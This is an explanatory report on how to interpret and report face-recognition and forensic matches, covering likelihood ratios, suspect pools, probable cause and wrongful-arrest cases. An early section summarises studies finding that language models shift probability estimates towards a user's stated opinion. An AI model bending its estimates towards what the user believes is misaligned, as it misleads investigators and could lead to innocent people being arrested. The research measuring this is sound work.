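Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user. It is hard to measure because a user's opinion can be evidence. For example, a detective who says she is sure may know something the assistant does not.

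*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) separates sycophancy from a model's response to anyone's opinion by asking for the same probability in three ways. One prompt gives only the evidence, another adds that some other person expects a particular outcome, and a third adds instead that the user expects it. If the user's opinion moves the model's estimate further than the other person's does, the difference counts as sycophancy.

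The researchers also check whether the model's final answer is consistent with its own figures. They take its starting probability for an outcome and its estimates of how probable the evidence would be with and without that outcome, then use Bayes' rule to calculate what the final answer should be.

For example, suppose an assistant thinks a man has a 1% chance of being the culprit before a match, that the culprit would match 90% of the time, and that an innocent man would match 1% of the time. After a match, it should say there is a 48% chance that he is the culprit. Suppose it does say 48% when asked neutrally, but says 55% when told that another detective suspects the man, and 70% when told that the user suspects him. The 15-point difference between the last two answers is sycophancy.

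In a police case, the other 7 points may also be a mistake. If the other detective suspects the man only because of the match, that opinion adds no evidence, and the assistant has counted the match twice.

Atwell and colleagues tested several models on how conversations such as negotiations would end, whether actions were moral, and whether behaviour was acceptable in a given country. They found sycophantic shifts towards the user's opinion throughout. When a model reacted too strongly to evidence, the user's opinion usually made its errors significantly larger. When a model reacted too weakly, the opinion could push it towards the right answer by accident. None of the three tasks involved a suspect, so the size of the effect in an investigation is unknown.

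Models can also keep endorsing a conclusion after evidence has weakened it. *DERELAB* (2026) found statistically significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. Several models correctly identified a new fact as weakening a conclusion, then endorsed the conclusion anyway in the same reply. The bias varied greatly with the type of reasoning. On a measure where zero means no bias, GPT-5.1 scored 0.935 for reasoning about what is usually true, but 0.246 for reasoning about what members of a category inherit from it. An assistant with this bias might agree that an alibi weakens the case against a man and still name him as the culprit.

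The order of a list can influence a model too. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked three models to compare pairs of options and then swapped the order. The swap changed the choice 30% of the time for GPT-4o-mini, 56% for Llama-3.3-70B and 66% for Qwen2.5-72B. The options were not suspects, but an investigator who gives an assistant a ranked list of faces should at least try the list in a different order.

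### Stated confidence, prompts and training

Atwell and colleagues cite earlier research showing that models can give well-calibrated probabilities when asked for them. That result may not carry over to rare events, where a small error matters most. The models that estimated that 0% of nurses perform surgery allowed for no exceptions. An assistant that gave an innocent person a zero probability of matching would make the same mistake, and its likelihood ratio would be infinite.

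An assistant can be consistent without being accurate. *BASIL* includes a prompt for how many times out of ten a model would give a certain answer. "Ten" could be the correct reply even if that answer is wrong every time. Because these studies collected numbers, ratings or choices, they can't show whether a model that writes "probably the same man" is right as often as the phrase implies.

A simple warning about bias may not help. Huang and colleagues tried one on a group of judgement problems that covers base rates as well as other biases, such as reluctance to abandon a bad investment. Accuracy was 4.4% lower with the warning than with a prompt that encouraged the bias. A similar warning worked very well against the habit of choosing whichever option came first. Huang and colleagues also adjusted the models' internal activity, which reduced biased answers by 26–32% but lowered Qwen's scores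 on tests of other abilities by up to 19 percentage points.

Letting a model reason before it answers looks more promising. In *DERELAB*, Qwen3-32B showed almost no bias in reasoning about what is usually true when it used its extended thinking mode. Training can also help. Atwell and colleagues significantly reduced both sycophancy and departures from Bayes' rule by rewarding models for answers consistent with their own starting figures.

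They also corrected the models' answers afterwards. Suppose a model's starting probabilities are 10% when they should be 1%. Its prior odds are 11 times too high, so its posterior odds must be divided by 11, which turns a final answer of 50% into about 8%. The correction reduced the models' errors, but working out what the starting probabilities should have been requires cases with known outcomes, and police rarely have enough of those.

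A calculation tool would remove most of the remaining arithmetic errors. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) let Gemini 2.5 Pro run Python code while it worked out which of several imaginary proteins best fitted a series of experiments. That task supplied the list of possible proteins, whereas an investigator's assistant has to decide who belongs in the pool of possible suspects. If the assistant enters a thousand people when it should have entered a million, the tool will do the sum correctly and still give a badly wrong answer.

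## What the report should say

An investigator can correct a wrong pool or a doubtful error rate only if the match report includes it. Most guidance on such reports is about evidence for court. The 2015 guideline of the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) does not cover reports that guide an investigation. In England and Wales, the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026) treats an investigative opinion as a range of possible explanations, without indicating how strong the evidence is. A search that produces a suspect does not fit this division between court and investigative reports, because police receive the result early in an investigation but may immediately treat it as evidence against one person. The report therefore needs what a court report contains, plus the size of the relevant pool.

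### Contents, in order

1. The two propositions compared, such as "the man in the footage is Mr K" and "the man in the footage is someone else, unrelated to Mr K".
2. The search: whose records it covered, how many there were, what counted as a match and how many people matched. If the analyst lowered the threshold and searched again, the report should mention both searches.
3. The likelihood ratio, with a range and the data behind it.
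4. The relevant pool, who chose it and why.
5. The number of innocent people expected to match, both in the searched set and in the whole pool.
6. The evidence against the match.
7. The one or two facts that would most change the conclusion if police checked them.

The likelihood ratio compares only the two propositions in the report, and both may be false. A ratio calculated against an unrelated man does not apply to the suspect's brother. ENFSI warns experts not to choose an alternative because it makes the ratio large, as "he has nothing to do with it" might. A suspect just found through a search has usually given no account yet, so the analyst has to choose the alternative. The Forensic Science Regulator accepts this if the report makes clear that the suspect did not supply the alternative and the expert offers to revise the evaluation once the suspect supplies one.

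An accurate report of a match can mislead if it covers only where the trace came from and not how it got there. In one of ENFSI's examples, a laboratory finds two rare fibres on a victim and cannot distinguish them from those of the suspect's jacket, but the alleged contact should have left many. Suppose the chance of finding only two is 1% if he attacked her and 5% if they had merely sat together on a bus. The likelihood ratio for the attack is then 0.2, even if the ratio for whether the fibres came from his jacket is in the thousands.

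ENFSI wants experts to estimate how probable each possible finding would be before they see the results, so that the results cannot influence the estimates. After a database search, the expert has already seen the result, so ENFSI suggests asking a colleague who has not seen it to make the estimates. An analyst can avoid the problem by writing down the pool, the threshold and the test data before running a face search.

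The precision of the likelihood ratio should depend on the data. The Forensic Science Regulator asks for two significant figures when the ratio is at least 10 and comes from a large, relevant data set. With limited data, the expert should give only an order of magnitude, such as "between ten and one hundred times more probable". An expert who relies on experience alone should use words instead of a number, and warn that other experts may disagree. The Regulator also considers a ratio above 1,000 unlikely for a single observation unless the expert has a relevant, high-quality data set.

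The earlier likelihood ratio of 8,000 assumed that an innocent person had exactly a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching. Suppose that chance was estimated from a test in which face recognition software wrongly matched 3 of 30,000 pairs of different people. Three errors are too few to measure the error rate well. The true rate could plausibly be from 1 in 48,000 to 1 in 3,400, which puts the ratio between about 2,700 and 39,000. A report that gave only the 8,000 would leave out this uncertainty.

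### Should the report give a probability?

Most forensic scientists think an expert should report the likelihood ratio and leave the prior odds, and therefore the posterior odds, to the court. Under ENFSI's guideline, experts should address the probability of the findings given each proposition, not the probability of the propositions. The international standard on interpretation, ISO's *Forensic sciences* (2025), applies to opinions based on human judgement and on statistical models. According to *Best practice for forensic anthropology reporting* (2026), the standard sets out the same likelihood-ratio framework. *Advancing a paradigm shift in evaluation of forensic evidence* (2022) lists forensic bodies in the UK, Ireland, Europe, Australia and New Zealand that endorse the framework.

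This division of labour makes sense because a laboratory analyst usually doesn't know the rest of the evidence, and learning about it could bias the comparison. If she included that evidence in her probability, the court might count it twice.

An investigator who gets no prior probability will supply one, and it may be very wrong. The Forensic Science Regulator recommends a caveat explaining that strong support for a proposition does not by itself make it more likely than the alternative. The caveat is correct, but a detective who reads it still can't tell whether the chance that the suspect is the culprit is 90% or 0.1%.

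*Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication* (Lund and Iyer, 2022) quotes wording that forensic scientists had suggested for reporting a likelihood ratio of 1,000. The wording states that the findings multiply the prior odds by 1,000. Its example uses even prior odds, which would be many people's first guess, and which become 1,000 to 1. It adds that the result will be lower for smaller prior odds, but not how much lower. After a database search with no other evidence, the prior odds may be 1 to 1,000,000, and the same findings would raise them only to 1 to 1,000.

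*Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies* (2024) gives an example from ballistics. A search compares a fired bullet or cartridge case with a list of 100,000 guns, each equally likely to be the one used, and the likelihood ratio for one gun is 10,000. The posterior odds that this gun was used are only about 1 to 10, a probability of 9%. A reader who assumed even prior odds would calculate a probability of 99.99%.

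### A table of probabilities

An analyst can use a table to show how much the prior matters without choosing one for the reader. This table uses a likelihood ratio of 1,000. It assumes that, before the match, everyone in the pool was equally likely to be the culprit, and that the culprit was certain to match.

| Other people who could have done it | Example of such a pool | Innocent people expected to match | Probability that the matching person is the culprit |
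|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | People with a key to a storeroom | 0.01 | 99% |
| 1,000 | Staff of a hospital | 1 | 50% |
| 100,000 | Adults in a small city | 100 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | Adults in a large city | 1,000 | 0.1% |

Each probability is the likelihood ratio divided by the sum of the ratio and the number of other people. An investigator can also use the table to add other evidence. An independent witness statement with a likelihood ratio of 20 has the same effect as dividing the number of other people by 20. If there are 100,000 other people, the investigator uses 5,000 instead, which gives a probability of 17%.

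Readers can misuse the table by picking whichever row suits them. A detective who already believes the suspect is guilty may decide that only 10 people could have done it. The analyst should therefore mark the rows that the known facts support, and explain why. For a match from a city-wide search with no other evidence, those would be the last two rows.

This goes further than the forensic guidance on court reports, but it suits an investigation better. A trial has a judge, opposing lawyers and other evidence to correct a juror's bad prior, while a detective may act on the match immediately. The Royal Statistical Society accepts posterior probabilities as advice to investigators. Sallavaci notes in *Algorithms on Trial* (2025) that the society does not rule them out entirely in court either. It allows them for intermediate facts, such as who left a stain, if the court asks for them and the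 expert states and justifies the prior.

### Whose likelihood ratio?

A report that leaves the prior to the reader still contains the analyst's judgement, because the likelihood ratio depends on choices that another analyst might make differently. Lund and Iyer raised this objection in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017). Bayes' rule describes how one person should update their own beliefs, so a juror should multiply their prior odds by their own likelihood ratio. The rule does not justify using the expert's ratio instead, because that mixes two people's beliefs.

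Lund and Iyer illustrate how much modelling choices matter by asking how likely a coin-tossing machine is to get heads on its next toss after five heads followed by three tails.

- One person assumes that the machine is fair and answers 50%.
- Another thinks the coin may favour one side and starts out with every degree of bias equally likely. After five heads in eight tosses, the answer is 60%.
- A third suspects that the machine drifts, so that each result depends on the one before. The last toss was tails, and tails had so far always followed tails, so the answer is 32.5%.

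All three saw the same tosses and applied Bayes' rule correctly.

The choice of comparison group also matters in a face search. In Grother's figures for one algorithm, the false match rate was about 15 times higher for young men from West Africa than for young men from eastern Europe. If the probe image is too dark to show which group the man belongs to, two analysts could justify different comparison groups and report likelihood ratios that differ by a factor of about 15.

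Lund and Iyer would let experts keep giving opinions, but they want readers to treat an expert's ratio as new information and ask how likely the expert would be to report that number if the proposition were true and if it were false. To answer, readers need to know how the method has performed on cases where the truth is known. Without this information, they should hardly change their minds, even if the expert reports an enormous ratio. A juror who knows nothing about the chemistry of glass can still understand that experts made no mistakes in 100 blind tests with glass from different manufacturers. But an error rate of 3% would produce no errors in 100 tests about one time in 20, so the tests alone cannot rule out a likelihood ratio as low as about 33.

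In *A response to "Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence"*, Gittelson, Berger and colleagues (2018) call the objection a straw man. They agree that jurors must form their own likelihood ratios, and say that nobody has recommended otherwise. In court, the expert explains the method and its validation, lawyers cross-examine the expert, and the jury accepts, rejects or modifies the expert's ratio. They also reject the idea of a "true" ratio from which the expert's might deviate, because a ratio describes what someone knows. They worry that if courts demand perfect numbers, experts may go back to declaring flatly that two traces match.

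Another reply, by Aitken, Nordgaard and colleagues (2018), argued that under reasonable assumptions the likelihood ratio is the only way to assess the uncertainty in evaluating evidence. Lund and Iyer answer that each person should then use the ratio in their own reasoning, but that it is not necessarily the best thing for one person to tell another. They also deny attacking a straw man, because several texts they quote assign the ratio to the expert and only the prior odds to the court.

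The two sides disagree more about the theory than about what a report should contain. Both want readers to learn how the method works and how well it has performed. But the reply by Gittelson and colleagues relies heavily on cross-examination, and nobody cross-examines a search result when it is sent to a detective. The report itself therefore has to include the test results, the comparison group and the other ratios that a reasonable analyst might have reached.

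### The presumption of innocence

Some legal critics think likelihood ratios have no place in criminal trials. Sallavaci sets out their argument and rejects it. The critics say that a likelihood ratio is useful only with a prior probability, and that the presumption of innocence requires this prior to be zero because any higher prior presumes guilt. Zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero, so on their view the evidence could never count.

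Sallavaci replies that a prior of zero would mean the defendant is certainly innocent, so no evidence could justify a conviction and there would be no reason to hold a trial. The presumption of innocence instead governs how the court treats the defendant and requires the prosecution to prove its case. Under a prior consistent with that presumption, the defendant would be as likely to be guilty as anyone else in the relevant pool, such as 1 in a million for a city of a million people.

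An analyst can consider what the evidence would look like if a proposition were true without believing the proposition. This answers the critics' further objection that calculating a ratio requires the analyst to assume, for half of the calculation, that the defendant is guilty. The analyst also considers the alternative, and for a DNA sample the proposition is usually only that the defendant's DNA is in it.

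This answer works, but Sallavaci is not consistent about the prior. She also writes in the same article that guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start of a trial, and that a juror asked for an honest opinion then could only say the accused is probably guilty. With a likelihood ratio of 1,000, a prior of 50% gives a probability of 99.9%, but a prior of 1 in a million gives 0.1%. It may be reasonable to think most defendants are guilty, because prosecutors usually have other evidence when they bring a case. But when a database match is the only reason for the prosecution, someone who raises the prior because the man is on trial and then applies the likelihood ratio for the match has counted the match twice. A report should never present 50% as a neutral starting point.

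### Numbers and words

Forensic scientists often translate likelihood ratios into words. ENFSI's 2015 guideline and the Regulator's 2026 guidance both include a scale:

| Likelihood ratio | ENFSI: support for the first proposition | Regulator: observations if the first proposition were true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | None at 1, weak from 2 | No more probable |
| 3 to 10 | Weak | Slightly more probable |
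| 10 to 100 | Moderate | More probable |
| 100 to 1,000 | Moderately strong | Much more probable |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Strong | Very much more probable |
| 10,000 to 1,000,000 | Very strong | Not on this scale |
| Over 1,000,000 | Extremely strong | Not on this scale |

Verbal labels describe only the evidence, so they can badly mislead readers about the case. A match with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 provides "strong support", but if a million other people could have committed the crime, the matching person has a 99.9% chance of being innocent.

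Experts may also use the words more loosely than the scales allow. *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* (2026) compares face examiners' conclusions with measured likelihood ratios. For one pair of photographs, most examiners chose "strong support" for the view that both showed the same person, but the measured ratio was only about 27, which is moderate support on ENFSI's 2015 scale. With 1,000 other possible culprits, a ratio of 27 gives a probability of 2.6%. Anyone who took "strong" to mean at least 1,000, as it does on the ENFSI scale, would put the probability at 50% or more.

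*Current state* (2026), a review of DNA transfer evidence, finds that the guidelines differ on whether experts must always assign numerical probabilities. ENFSI requires these probabilities, even if they are based on experience, while the Regulator allows a purely verbal assessment in some cases. Both say that any verbal expression should follow from the assessment and that nobody should convert it back into a number.

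Rewording an expert's conclusion can change its meaning. Sallavaci describes the English case *R v T*, in which the judge preferred "could have" to the expert's "moderate support". This wording caused confusion and led to the prosecutor's fallacy. "Could have" doesn't convey the strength of the evidence, because a shoe "could have" made a mark whether the likelihood ratio is 2 or 2,000.

Describing the strength of evidence in words is especially risky when the evidence is weak. In *The Expression and Interpretation of Uncertain Forensic Science Evidence*, Martire, Kemp and colleagues (2013) had people read about a theft trial in which an expert described the strength of the evidence in words or as a likelihood ratio. Overall, the two formats changed people's beliefs by similar amounts, both much less than Bayes' rule requires. But people who read that the evidence weakly supported guilt tended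 to lower their estimate of guilt. This "weak evidence effect" was most apparent when the expert used words.

Suppose a detective thinks there is a 10% chance that a man is the culprit, then learns of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5. The chance should rise to 36%. If the report calls this "weak support", the detective may think that a stronger case would have produced better evidence, and lower the estimate to 5%. ENFSI warns experts about this misreading and tells them to state the alternative explicitly, with extra explanation if necessary. A clearer sentence would be "This result is five times more probable if he is the culprit than if he is not, so it slightly strengthens the case against him."

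The best way to describe the strength of a match may depend on the type of evidence and on what readers already believe about it. Thompson and Newman (2015), in *Lay Understanding of Forensic Statistics*, tested descriptions of DNA and shoeprint matches that used chance-match probabilities, likelihood ratios or words. Stronger DNA evidence led to more guilty verdicts in all three formats. Stronger shoeprint evidence did so only when the expert gave the chance-match probability.

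Stating statistics as counts of people seems to help readers most when they have to combine a match with a base rate. In *Communicating Statistical Information*, Hoffrage, Lindsey and colleagues (2000) gave criminal case files that included a DNA match to law students and to professionals who would soon qualify as judges. When the files gave the statistics as probabilities, 13% of the professionals and under 1% of the students correctly worked out the chance that the defendant was the source. When the files gave the same statistics as natural frequencies (counts of people, such as "10 out of 10 million"), 68% of the professionals and 44% of the students did.

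The report should give the number of innocent people expected to match. "About 100 innocent people in this city would also match" is easier to use than "the chance-match probability is 0.001". Very small expected counts, such as 0.002 people, are less intuitive. In that case the report could say that if 500 cities of this size each had such a crime, we would expect one innocent match in total.

### A report on an invented face match

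Suppose a camera records a burglar leaving a pharmacy, and police search for his face. The software's output, like the figure in Robert Dillon's warrant application, might be "Mr K: 93% match". A full report on the same search could begin:

> Mr K is one of three men whom the software matched to the man in the footage. On this result alone, there is about a 5% chance that he is that man. Under reasonable assumptions, the chance ranges from 1% to 15%.

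The rest of the report would give the details:

| Item | What the report says |
|---|---|
| Propositions | The man in the footage is Mr K, or he is another man from the pool below who is not related to Mr K. |
| Search | The analyst searched photographs of 60,000 local men, one of each, with a threshold of 92. Mr K scored 93.1, and two others scored 92.8 and 92.3. These scores are not percentages. The analyst ran no other searches. |
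| Likelihood ratio | About 10,000, with a range of 6,000 to 18,000. In tests with similar footage, the software matched 100 of 200 pairs of the same man and 15 of 300,000 pairs of different men. The test footage was slightly sharper, so the true ratio may be lower. |
| Relevant pool | About 200,000 men aged 16 to 65 who live within an hour's drive, including the 60,000 in the gallery. The analyst chose this figure from census data. The detective in charge considers anything from 100,000 to 500,000 plausible. |
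| Innocent people expected to match | About 3 in the gallery, and about 10 if the software had searched the whole pool. |
| Probability that Mr K is the man | 10% with a pool of 100,000, 5% with 200,000 and 2% with 500,000. |
| Evidence against | Mr K's police record lists a tattoo on his right forearm. The footage shows the burglar's right forearm for two seconds, and no tattoo is visible. The 5% does not take this into account. |
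| What would most change the conclusion | A clearer frame of the forearm could rule Mr K out. So could proof that he was elsewhere at 6:40 p.m. on 2 March. |

The gallery holds 30% of the pool, and the software finds the right man half the time when he is in the gallery, so the search had a 15% chance of finding the burglar. Three men matched, as many as we would expect from coincidence alone, so that number gives no reason to raise or lower the 15%. Dividing the 15% equally among the three gives the 5% for each man.

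The tattoo could matter more than anything else in the report. Suppose Mr K's tattoo has a 20% chance of not showing up in the blurred footage, and 90% of other men would show no tattoo. The likelihood ratio for seeing no tattoo is then 0.2 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.22, which lowers the chance that he is the man in the footage from 5% to about 1%. The analyst keeps this out of the headline figure because it depends on a guess about the footage and a detective might otherwise count it twice.

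The message "Mr K: 93% match" contains none of this. A detective who read 93% as the probability that Mr K is the man would overestimate it by a factor of nearly 20, and would not know that two other men matched almost as well. The first three sentences of the full report would fit in the same message.

### When the pool or the error rate is unknown

An AI assistant will often have to write about a match without some of these numbers. If it has the likelihood ratio but not the size of the pool, it can tell the investigator how small the pool would have to be for the match to be probably right. A single match with a ratio of 10,000 is more likely right than wrong only if fewer than 10,000 other people could have committed the crime. For the match to be at least 95% likely to be right, there would have to be fewer than about 530 such people. A detective may not be able to estimate the pool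 exactly, but will usually know whether it is larger than that.

If the pool is known but the error rate is not, the assistant can work out how low the error rate must be for the match to be more likely right than wrong. With 200,000 other possible culprits, the software would have to wrongly match fewer than 1 innocent person in 200,000. The investigator can then ask the developer whether any test has shown an error rate that low. "No errors in 1,000 tests" would not be enough, because software with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 could easily produce that result.

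The assistant should not fill the gap with a typical figure from another system, or with the similarity score. ENFSI holds that an expert who cannot assign a likelihood ratio cannot properly evaluate the findings. The Forensic Science Regulator lists phrases that experts should avoid when they have only one side's account, and the assistant should avoid them here too. One is "consistent with", because the same findings may be just as consistent with the alternative. Another is "what I would expect" if the prosecution were right, which leaves out what to expect if it were wrong. The Regulator also advises that "apologetic silence is preferable to giving misleading answers" on questions of criminal liability that science cannot answer.

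When both numbers are missing, the assistant still has something useful to write:

> The software ranked Mr K first, but it ranks someone first in every search. This result cannot be turned into a probability that Mr K is the man without the software's error rate on images like this one and an estimate of how many people could have committed the crime. The developer may have the error rate. Before relying on the match, investigators should check where Mr K lives, where he was at the time, and whether any visible feature rules him out.

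If the detective says she is sure it is him and still asks for a percentage, the answer should stay the same unless she also supplies one of the missing numbers or new evidence.

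## Deciding what a match justifies

If a detective knows that a man has a 4% chance of being the culprit, the right next step depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Looking up whether he was in prison on the day of the crime takes minutes and does him no harm if he is innocent, but an arrest can make him lose his job.

### Ten candidates at 4% each

Suppose a face search returns ten people who each have a 4% chance of being the culprit, so there is a 40% chance that the culprit is among them. A detective spends two hours on each person, checking addresses, work records and other signs of where they were. Each search then takes 20 hours of detective work, or 50 hours on average for each culprit who appears on such a list.

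If the check clears 80% of innocent people and never clears a culprit, about 5 innocent people and 1 culprit remain out of every 25 candidates. Each of them has a 17% chance of being the culprit. A second, independent check that is just as good would raise this to 51% for anyone it also fails to clear.

If the police instead arrested everyone on such lists, they would detain 24 innocent people for each culprit. If they held each one for 30 hours, as Detroit police held Robert Williams, those 24 people would spend a total of 720 hours in custody. The harm can also last long after release. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes an innocent Jacksonville man whose arrest cost him $45,000 and led a court to separate him from his daughter. If all 24 people lost that much money, their losses would total more than $1 million.

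Call the probability of guilt p, the benefit of arresting a culprit B, and the harm of arresting an innocent person H. An arrest does more good than harm on average if:

p × B > (1 − p) × H, or equivalently p > H / (B + H)

If we think a wrongful arrest does as much harm as a correct arrest does good, we should require a probability above 50% that the suspect is the culprit. If we think it does three times as much harm, we should require more than 75%. Arresting a candidate with a 4% probability of being the culprit makes sense only if the benefit of catching one culprit outweighs the harm of 24 wrongful arrests.

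Delay can also hurt an investigation, because shops delete footage and culprits leave town. That is a reason to save the footage first and make the checks quickly.

### Probable cause has no fixed percentage

US police can look up records and ask people questions they are free not to answer, without suspecting them of anything. To stop someone briefly, police need reasonable suspicion, which must rest on specific facts. To arrest someone, they need probable cause, meaning facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe the suspect committed a crime.

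The Supreme Court said in *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003) that probable cause cannot be reduced to percentages. The "fair probability" standard at issue in *Chatrie* dates from *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), and four justices wrote in *Texas v. Brown* (1983) that the officer's belief need not be more likely true than false. So police might be able to arrest a candidate who has a 40% chance of being the right person, but these cases give little support for an arrest at 4%.

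Because probable cause has no numerical threshold, judges can weigh facts that nobody can quantify, but two judges can also reach different decisions about the same 30% candidate. An analyst or AI assistant should therefore report the probability and the evidence behind it, without saying that the match "amounts to probable cause".

Police cannot search someone just for being near a crime or a criminal. In *Ybarra v. Illinois* (1979), police had a warrant to search a tavern and its bartender for heroin. They also searched the customers and found heroin on one of them, Ventura Ybarra. The Supreme Court ruled that searching him was unlawful because police had no reason to suspect him in particular. The heroin did not justify the search, since police learned of it only by searching him.

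In *Pringle*, by contrast, the Court upheld an arrest. Police had found cocaine in a car with three men inside, none of whom would say whose it was, and arrested all three. If exactly one man was guilty and nothing distinguished them, each had a 1 in 3 chance of being the owner. But the Court thought an officer could reasonably infer that the men were dealing drugs together, which would make each more likely to be guilty. The people on a geofence list are usually strangers to one another, like the customers in the tavern, and in *Chatrie* each phone started with only about a 1.6% chance of being the robber's.

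### A Kentucky judge rules on a face match

In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky applied the probable cause standard directly to face recognition. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), citing Reuters, describes *Osorio v. Kilmer*. Police arrested and jailed Alain Vizcay Osorio on suspicion of trying to cash a fraudulent check. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he was not at the bank when the check was presented. He is suing Ryan Kilmer, a detective in Florence, Kentucky, accusing him of relying solely on a face match.

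Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the lawsuit. He ruled that the Constitution forbids an arrest based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone committed a crime. A judge had issued an arrest warrant, but Meredith saw "good reason" to think the judge would not have done so if Kilmer had fully explained how he settled on Osorio.

Kilmer denies wrongdoing. He argued that he had qualified immunity, which protects officials from lawsuits unless they violated clearly established law. Meredith held that it does not protect him at this stage.

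The ruling has limited reach. When a defendant asks a judge to dismiss a case this early, the judge has to assume the plaintiff's allegations are true, so no court has yet found that Kilmer relied on the match alone. Other judges may find the reasoning persuasive, but a district court's decision does not bind them, and a higher court could reverse it.

It also leaves open what counts as corroboration. A detective could cite a witness who picked the suspect's photograph, as in Robert Dillon's case. But based on the earlier lineup experiment, that identification would raise a 4% chance that the suspect is the culprit to only between 10% and 22%.

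A flat ban on relying on uncorroborated matches treats reliable and unreliable matches alike. If the photograph is as good as a mugshot and the threshold is strict, a match could have a 95% or even 99% chance of being right, which is better than much of the evidence police use to make arrests. The best defence of the ban is that a judge reading a warrant application usually cannot tell such a match from one with a 4% chance of being right, because the application omits the threshold, the other candidates and the error rate.

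A court can also suppress evidence if the police omit such facts. In the Ohio case *State v. Tolbert*, NACDL, an association of US criminal defence lawyers, and others filed a brief arguing that suppression was right because the detective made deliberate or reckless false statements when applying for a search warrant. They also argue that a face match cannot be a positive identification.

### Why "lead only" policies have not prevented arrests

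Many police departments already prohibit arrests based on a face match alone. According to Osorio's complaint, his arrest broke the Florence department's policy, which allows face recognition to provide leads but not to establish a suspect's identity. Ban the Cams' *New federal lawsuit cites WESH 2 reporting on wrongful arrest* (2026), a summary on a campaign site, describes similar allegations about Dillon and another Florida man, Burgess, whom police wrongly accused of fraud and theft.

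In Reno, Nevada, an officer named Jager arrested a man named Killinger after a face recognition match. According to Killinger's amended complaint, quoted by Biometric Update, Jager accepted full responsibility when he testified in January 2026. He agreed that an arrest based on face recognition required corroboration and that there had been none.

Burt (2026) reports in *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* that Reno's liability depends on how it trained its officers. US cities do not have to pay for an officer's constitutional violation merely because they employ the officer, so the plaintiff has to show that the city itself was at fault.

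Poor training is only part of the explanation. Most "lead only" policies forbid relying *solely* on the match, so an officer can comply by adding almost any other evidence, including a witness who notices the same resemblance the software detected. Automation bias may also contribute. Vagle (2026) discusses police use of AI in similar terms in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*.

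Additional approvals help less than they seem to. Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) quotes Detroit police saying that only general policies applied when they arrested Williams, and that they later created a face recognition policy with three independent sign-offs. Even so, a woman who was eight months pregnant said Detroit police had wrongly charged her with carjacking. Fortune (2024) reports that the police chief then announced that police would need other evidence that a suspect had the "means, ability and opportunity" to commit the crime.

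Suppose each of three reviewers approves 70% of true matches and 30% of innocent look-alikes. If they judged independently, three approvals would have a combined likelihood ratio of about 13 and would raise the probability that a candidate is the true match from 4% to 35%. If the second and third reviewers followed the first, the ratio would be 2.3 and the probability would rise to only 9%. Since all three look at the same pair of photographs, the true figure is probably in between.

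### Detroit's settlement

Detroit now has much stricter rules, which it accepted in June 2024 to settle Williams's lawsuit. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) contains the agreement, which the court can enforce for four years. The city did not admit liability.

An arrest now requires "additional independent reliable evidence". A face match plus a lineup identification is not enough. Police also need an independent and reliable reason to suspect someone before putting them in a lineup, and the lineup cannot include a photograph that came from the face search. In its summary of the agreement, ACLU (2024) calls a lineup based only on a face match "rigged", because a computer has already determined that one of the photographs looks like the culprit.

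The rules also restrict face recognition to cases of robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide and first-degree home invasion, so police could no longer use it in a theft case like Williams's. A second examiner and a supervisor must approve each lead. An officer who breaks the policy commits major misconduct, and the stated penalty is dismissal.

A report on the match must accompany any warrant request. It has to include the probe image, describe any flaws or alterations in it, and warn that every result is false if the culprit has no photograph in the database. It also has to state how many other photographs of the matched person the database holds, and when police took each one. If the database holds six photographs of a man and the software picked out only one, the other five may be evidence against the match.

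But the directive does not require the report to include the number of candidates, their scores or the software's error rate. A judge reading it will know that the match is only a lead, but will still have trouble telling a candidate with a 4% chance of being the right person from one with a 60% chance.

The settlement also required police to audit arrests and warrants that followed face recognition leads between February 2017 and August 2023. They had to record what independent evidence supported each one, and notify the prosecutor if there was none. Such an audit can show how often officers acted on a match without other evidence, but not how many of the people they arrested were innocent, because an innocent person can have some evidence against them and a guilty person may have none.

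### Indiana's lineup law

Indiana put similar limits into state law in 2025, effective 1 July (Indiana Office of Court Services, *Eyewitness identification procedures*, 2025). According to BillTrack50's summary, *IN SB0141* (2025), face recognition cannot be the sole basis for identifying a suspect. A lineup must contain only one suspect and at least five fillers who resemble the suspect. Police must tell the witness that the culprit may not be in the lineup.

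These are sensible rules for any lineup, but even with similar-looking fillers, an innocent man the software picked may still look the most like the culprit.

Detroit's rules cover only one department, but they are stricter than Indiana's statewide law about arrests and about what police must disclose. While the Indiana bill was in committee, the Indiana Office of Court Services (2025) reported that a court might suppress an identification if police broke the lineup rules, but BillTrack50's summary of the law mentions only that a defendant can use a violation to support a claim of misidentification.

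Neither set of rules specifies how strong the additional evidence must be. Raising a candidate's probability from 4% to 50% takes independent evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 24, and raising it to 90% takes 216. Detroit's examples include cell phone data, eyewitness testimony and DNA. DNA could easily exceed 216, while a phone's presence in a busy district might not reach 24. The evidence also has to distinguish the candidate from the software's other look-alikes. If the gallery contains only local people, for example, learning that the candidate lives locally adds nothing.

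### Rules for trials and rules in Europe

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would require machine output offered in US federal courts without an expert witness to meet the reliability standards for expert testimony, including sufficient data and a reliable method, properly applied. Simple scientific instruments would be exempt. The federal judiciary published the proposal for comment in August 2025, and under its usual timetable the rule could not take effect before December 2027. *The Coming Use and Misuse of Artificial Intelligence in the Courtroom* (2026) argues for also amending the rules of civil and criminal procedure.

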